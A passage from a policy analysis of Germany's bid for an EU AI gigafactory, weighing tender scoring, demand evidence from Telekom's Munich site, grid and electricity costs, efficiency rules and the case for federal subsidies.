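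The operator of a gigafactory cannot simply charge public users more if other customers stay away, because it has to name its prices in the bid. Price counts for a quarter of the final score, and the cheapest bidder gets full marks. Two consortia might plan identical sites and set their prices by the formula above, with one expecting 80 per cent utilisation and the other 60 per cent. The more cautious one would get 75 out of 100 points for price and lose about six points in the overall score.

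EuroHPC JU also gives more points for more chips. A bidder for a large site gains ten points overall by offering 70,000 H100-equivalents in phase one and 200,000 in phase two instead of the minimum. At 70,000, the fixed public purchase in the calculation above would cover under 6 per cent of capacity instead of 10. Both rules favour bidders who are optimistic about demand. Independent financial experts check the business plans, which limits what bidders can promise, but the experts have little experience of European sites this large to draw on.

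In phase two, 80 per cent of the public price will follow inflation and an index of what cloud companies charge for leading AI chips. If those charges halved and inflation were zero, the public price for the same performance would fall by 40 per cent. This protects taxpayers from overpaying but leaves the operator with much of the risk that computing time becomes cheaper.

### How much demand Germany has

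The best evidence that German companies will pay for computing capacity in Germany is Telekom's expansion in Munich. Telekom's statements about demand are partly advertising, but its further investment of €250 million suggests that it trusts its own figures. Abolhassan said he could easily fill another six or seven floors, and Telekom is already planning a third stage.

The Ifo Institute's finding that Germany is not ready to benefit fully from AI seems to conflict with this, but both can be true if demand comes mainly from companies that already have AI specialists. Munich's named users are mostly large industrial companies and young technology firms. The small and medium-sized companies in which Merz sees the greatest potential are harder to win as customers. Abolhassan said they need advice because turning a general AI model into an industrial application is not easy. The skills shortage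 and paper-based processes that Ifo describes would hold back these companies in particular.

Abolhassan said that demand in Munich was mainly for the Blackwell chips, and that the other class of cards was harder to sell and needed more explaining. A gigafactory operator that chose the wrong hardware could have idle machines even in a strong market.

A 20-megawatt site can show that Telekom can build and run an AI data centre and find industrial customers for it. It is also a fair guide to the first phase of a large gigafactory, which could be just as small, but a much poorer guide to the 150 megawatts required in phase two or to a site of several hundred megawatts. The first customers to sign up are usually those with the most urgent need, and the Munich site opened when they had few alternatives in Germany. Up to seven gigafactories could open around the same time and compete for the same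 companies. Even a sold-out site can lose money, so Telekom's prices and the length of its contracts also matter.

Telekom filled the first stage of its Munich site in nine months. If that stage had about 10 megawatts, half of the planned total, the rate was roughly 13 megawatts a year. At that rate, a 150-megawatt site would take more than 11 years to fill, and its first chips would be long out of date by then. Filling it in five years would take 30 megawatts of new demand a year, a little over twice the Munich rate, which is plausible if German companies' use of AI keeps growing quickly. Filling a 300-megawatt site in five years would take four and a half times the Munich rate, which is hard to justify from Telekom's sales so far.

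Large foreign technology companies could fill the gap. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that EuroHPC JU allows them to be anchor customers, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of the new capacity in European data centres. They could also run their own services in a gigafactory without meeting all of its sovereignty conditions, although the operator would still have to screen their users. A long contract with one of them might satisfy Höttges's investors. But Merz wants a gigafactory to make Germany less dependent on such companies, and German firms could not use the chips they rented.

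Telekom can also do without a gigafactory and keep adding capacity in smaller steps as customers sign up. It would give up the guaranteed public purchase, but it would not have to commit now to 100,000 H100-equivalents for customers it has yet to find.

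## Disputes over electricity and public cost

Höttges says that electricity is not the limiting factor for a gigafactory, but some members of the Bundestag and some researchers think German power is too expensive for AI. Environmental groups fear that the government is giving up efficiency rules to attract data centres. A gigafactory would also need several hundred million euros of federal money to pay for computing time that public bodies might not use.

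### The data centre strategy

Germany's federal government published its data centre strategy, the *Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, in March 2026. The government wants to at least double the country's data centre capacity between 2025 and 2030 and at least quadruple the part used for AI and high-performance computing.

Estimates of Germany's existing AI computing capacity differ depending on which sites are counted. The government relies on the Borderstep Institute, which put the connected load of all computing equipment in German data centres at 2,980 megawatts in 2025, with just under 500 megawatts in use for AI and high-performance computing. The consulting firm Deloitte arrived at 1,600 megawatts because it counted every site that could in principle run AI. The goal of doubling total capacity and quadrupling AI capacity only makes sense with the lower figure, since four times 1,600 megawatts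 would be 6,400, more than the 5,960 megawatts all German data centres would have after doubling.

Quadrupling 500 megawatts means adding about 1,500. How much electricity that takes depends on how hard the machines work:

At the average use of today's data centres: 1,500 MW × 7.0 GWh per MW ≈ 10.6 TWh a year

At full load all year, with today's average overhead: 1,500 MW × 8,760 h × 1.43 ≈ 18.8 TWh a year

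The factor 1.43 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. Most of the electricity not used for computing goes to cooling. All German data centres used about 21 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 4 per cent of national consumption, so the AI goal alone would add another 2 to 3.6 per cent. One 150-megawatt gigafactory would provide a tenth of the extra capacity.

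The government's goal for AI capacity roughly matches what the Borderstep institute already expected, which was about 2,000 megawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030. The goal of doubling total capacity is more ambitious, as it exceeds Borderstep's forecast by almost 1,000 megawatts. Both goals are modest by international standards. Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer put Germany's share of the world's AI compute at under 2 per cent and found that France, Britain, India and the Gulf states were expanding more ambitiously, even if Germany gets its gigafactory.

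Most of the measures in the strategy are promises to draft proposals, hold talks or lobby in Brussels. The government wants to start all of them within 12 months, but any extra spending depends on the budget.

### Grid connections and competing users

The government concedes that grid capacity is scarce and connections are slow. The Frankfurt area, which has more than a third of Germany's data centre capacity, is reaching the limits of its grid. Data centres compete for connections with factories that are switching to electricity, large heat pumps and, above all, batteries. The four transmission grid operators have received requests from battery projects for hundreds of gigawatts, several times Germany's peak demand. Many of these batteries will never be built, but speculative requests can delay serious ones if operators reserve capacity too early.

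In late 2025 the government changed the connection rules to stop such projects from blocking the queue. It now wants to give transmission operators more freedom to reserve capacity for data centres. It also wants reservations in the regional grids to depend on a project's progress. The government promotes flexible connection agreements, under which a site gets a limited connection immediately and more power as the grid grows. This would suit a gigafactory, because the EU tender allows it to open with 20–50 megawatts and expand later.

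After press reports cast doubt on the power supply for a gigafactory in Bavaria, where Höttges would most like to build, a member of the state parliament asked how the state government would secure it. Höttges's assessment deserves some weight, since he is already complaining about the terms of the tender and has no obvious reason to hide a second problem. But it covers only the sites his company has looked at. Former power stations already have strong grid connections, and the Schwarz Group is building on such a site in Lübbenau. The government wants to identify more of these sites as preferred areas. A bidder without one could wait years for a connection.

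In August 2025 the government told the Bundestag that it had no separate findings on how AI data centres affect grid stability. By March 2026 it had written that commercial data centres can change their power draw very quickly, and that grid operators need new technical standards before they can connect many of them in one region.

### What expensive electricity adds to the bill

Citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, a group of Bundestag members from the far-right AfD, led by Ruben Rupp, argued in 2025 that electricity makes up about 60 per cent of a data centre's operating costs and is twice as expensive in Germany as in the United States. *Cybernation Deutschland* (Binnig, Peters et al., 2025) also describes energy as the dominant running cost of a gigafactory and German power as very expensive.

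In its reply to the AfD, *Zum aktuellen und künftigen Energiebedarf einer deutschen KI-Recheninfrastruktur* (2025), the Bundesregierung agreed that electricity is the largest operating cost but said it knew of no company that had dropped an AI data centre because of power prices. It argued that being near internet hubs, customers and data was much more important for applications that need a fast response. That is reasonable for applications such as robotics, but it does not apply to training, which can run anywhere. Seven months later, the Bundesregierung wrote in its strategy that companies build AI data centres where power is cheap.

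Operating costs exclude chips, however, and electricity is a smaller share of the total once chips are included. A 100-megawatt site at full load uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, so each cent per kilowatt-hour adds €8.76 million to its annual electricity bill. If EuroHPC JU's minimum of €4–5 billion buys 150 megawatts, a 100-megawatt site costs about €3 billion, or €600 million a year over five years. Most of that is for chips and other computing equipment.

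American industrial customers paid between 8 and 9 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, or about 7.5 euro cents. If German prices are twice as high, German customers pay about 7.5 euro cents more. Spain is a more direct rival because it is competing with Germany for a large gigafactory. Its wholesale price averaged about 6.5 euro cents in 2025, compared with about 9 in Germany. Italy, another competitor, has higher wholesale prices than Germany. Wholesale prices exclude grid fees and taxes, so the Spanish comparison is only a rough guide to what an operator would pay.

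| Price gap per kWh | Extra cost per year | Extra cost over five years | Compared with €600 million a year for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | €8.8 million | €44 million | 1.5% |
| 2.5 cents (Spain, wholesale) | €21.9 million | €110 million | 3.7% |
| 7.5 cents (United States) | €65.7 million | €329 million | 11% |

Counting only investment and electricity, the German site would cost about €731 million a year, about 10 per cent more than the American site's €666 million. The German operator could make up the difference by selling 88 per cent of its computing time if the American operator sold 80 per cent. This supports Höttges's view that customers matter more than electricity. Still, a 10 per cent difference is a serious handicap for a company that sells plain computing time worldwide, though much less so for one whose customers will pay extra to keep their data in Germany.

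The government already lowers the price of electricity. It uses the federal budget to cover the costs of supporting renewable electricity, which consumers used to pay through a surcharge, and values this relief at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. In 2025 it also announced €6.5 billion towards grid costs, which it said would save customers up to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. It is asking the European Commission to let data centres receive compensation for the carbon costs in their electricity price, as some heavy industries do.

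### Waste heat and the Energy Efficiency Act

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses ends up as heat. Under the Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, a site that opens from July 2028 must pass on at least 20 per cent of its energy for reuse, for example to a district heating network. Within two years of opening, its total energy use must also be no more than 1.2 times that of its computing equipment (a PUE of 1.2). Both rules would apply to a gigafactory that opens in autumn 2028. For a 100-megawatt site, 20 per cent is about 175 gigawatt-hours a year, enough to heat about 12,000 homes that need 15 megawatt-hours each. The Act allows exceptions, such as when no nearby heating network accepts the operator's offer of heat.

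The cabinet adopted a bill on 24 June 2026 that would give data centres more time to meet efficiency requirements and switch to renewable electricity, according to Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026). By early October it had reached the Bundestag's economy and energy committee, where environmental groups and the industry disagreed ahead of an expert hearing, according to Oder's *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (2026). No final vote has been reported, and the current Act requires data centres to cover all their electricity use from renewable sources from 1 January 2027. They can comply by buying enough renewable power to match their use over the year, regardless of the mix on the grid at any given hour.

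Greenpeace's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) describes the ministry's earlier draft as a deep erosion of regulatory ambition. The digital rights group AlgorithmWatch (2026) objected that the draft weakened the PUE limits and, for new buildings, replaced the PUE measured in operation with one calculated at the design stage. The two values differ greatly at a site with few customers, where cooling and power systems run for machines that do little work. The government argues that operators who rent out space cannot control how much their customers compute, but a design value would also hide the waste at a half-empty gigafactory.

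*Abwärme Rechenzentren* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports an estimate by the research institute Fraunhofer ISI that the planned exemptions would waste 80 terawatt-hours of data-centre heat worth €5.8 billion by 2045. The estimate values the heat at about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a price operators can get only where a heating network is close enough to use it. The government replies that places with a strong grid connection often have no such network. Operators also owe tax on heat they give away, and the government is seeking a tax exemption in Brussels.

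The current German duties go far beyond EU law, according to Bitkom's *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). The government's draft still goes beyond the EU directive in places, according to the German Energy Agency's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des „Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie“* (2026).

The Act has a limited effect on total consumption. A report for the economy ministry, cited by the campaign group LobbyControl, found that data centres would use about 2.5 terawatt-hours more in 2030 without the Act. The planned growth in AI would add at least four times that. The strongest reason to keep the waste-heat duty is that it gives people near a data centre something in return.

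### Local acceptance

Economy minister Katherina Reiche has warned against a general rejection of data centres, as has happened in parts of the United States, where residents have fought new sites over electricity bills, water and noise. German municipalities also have a financial reason to hesitate. Companies with several sites split their local trade tax between municipalities according to wages, and a data centre employs few people for its size, so a town can give up land and grid capacity and receive little tax. The government is considering a special formula for dividing the tax from data centres, as already exists for wind and solar farms.

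This would probably do more for acceptance than appeals to national sovereignty. Reiche's own bill conflicts with her warning, because cheap heat is one of the few benefits of a data centre that neighbours would notice.

### Federal money for a gigafactory

In August 2025, the government told the Bundestag that investors would have to cover about two-thirds of a gigafactory's cost, then expected to be €3–5 billion (Bundesregierung, *Zum möglichen Aufbau einer KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland*, 2025). It was still exploring how it could contribute. It later gave the budget committee a figure of €805 million, according to written questions from the Left party (Lemke, Bremer and colleagues, *Pläne für eine europäische KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland*, 2026). The money is to come from the government's debt-financed special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality.

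The €805 million is consistent with the tender that followed. At the 17 per cent limit, it would be enough for a site with €4.7 billion of computing equipment. It would cover the €200 million for phase one and three-quarters of the maximum for phase two. However, it is a planning figure, and no later figure is known.

Lemke and colleagues also asked who would pay if construction costs rose and whether the consortium would have to set money aside for closing the site. The tender largely settled the first question by making the consortium responsible for extra construction costs. But if the consortium runs out of money halfway through, the government will face pressure to rescue a project that the chancellor has called a key task.

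Public support goes beyond the €805 million. By the government's figures, the general relief on electricity prices would be worth up to €70 million a year at a 100-megawatt site, more than the roughly €40 million Germany would pay for computing time in phase one. Other electricity users also get the relief, so it is not a subsidy for AI, but each new data centre adds to its cost.

### Is a subsidy the best use of the money?

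The argument for a subsidy is that the first operator to build a gigafactory bears the loss if there are too few customers, while its competitors can copy it if there are enough. Private investors will therefore build less, or later, than would be good for the country. If the state buys computing capacity, it shares this risk and, unlike with a grant, gets something it can use. The government expects demand from researchers, public offices and the federal security agencies.

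The purchase also protects taxpayers from part of the risk that the chips become outdated within a few years, because the consortium owns them. But the public price follows cloud prices only in phase two, so if comparable computing time halved in price during phase one, taxpayers could pay twice the market price.

Idle capacity is the bigger danger. If public users needed only half of the chip-hours the EU and Germany had bought, each hour used would effectively cost €4.64 instead of the average sample price of €2.32. The federal government has not published the states' answers about how many GPUs they need, and it writes in its own strategy that future demand for AI compute remains unclear.

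A subsidy may also pay for something that companies would have built anyway. Telekom built its Munich site without state money. In the same strategy, the government calls the gigafactory a primarily commercial project that needs a self-supporting business model. If it has one, the public money mainly gets the site built sooner or makes it larger; otherwise, five years of public purchases will only delay its failure.

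The government could instead give the money to universities and Mittelstand companies as vouchers, to spend on computing from any provider that meets its security conditions. At €2.32 an hour, €805 million would pay for about 7,900 H100-equivalents around the clock for five years. The government would then support only computing that someone wants, and could stop if demand failed to appear. But vouchers would not attract the EU's contribution, which Germany can get only by promising money for a gigafactory, and they would give an investor less certainty than a five-year contract.

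For phase one, the EU's matching €200 million makes the gigafactory the better offer, provided the government can name enough users before it signs. The case for the further €800 million is much weaker until those users turn up.
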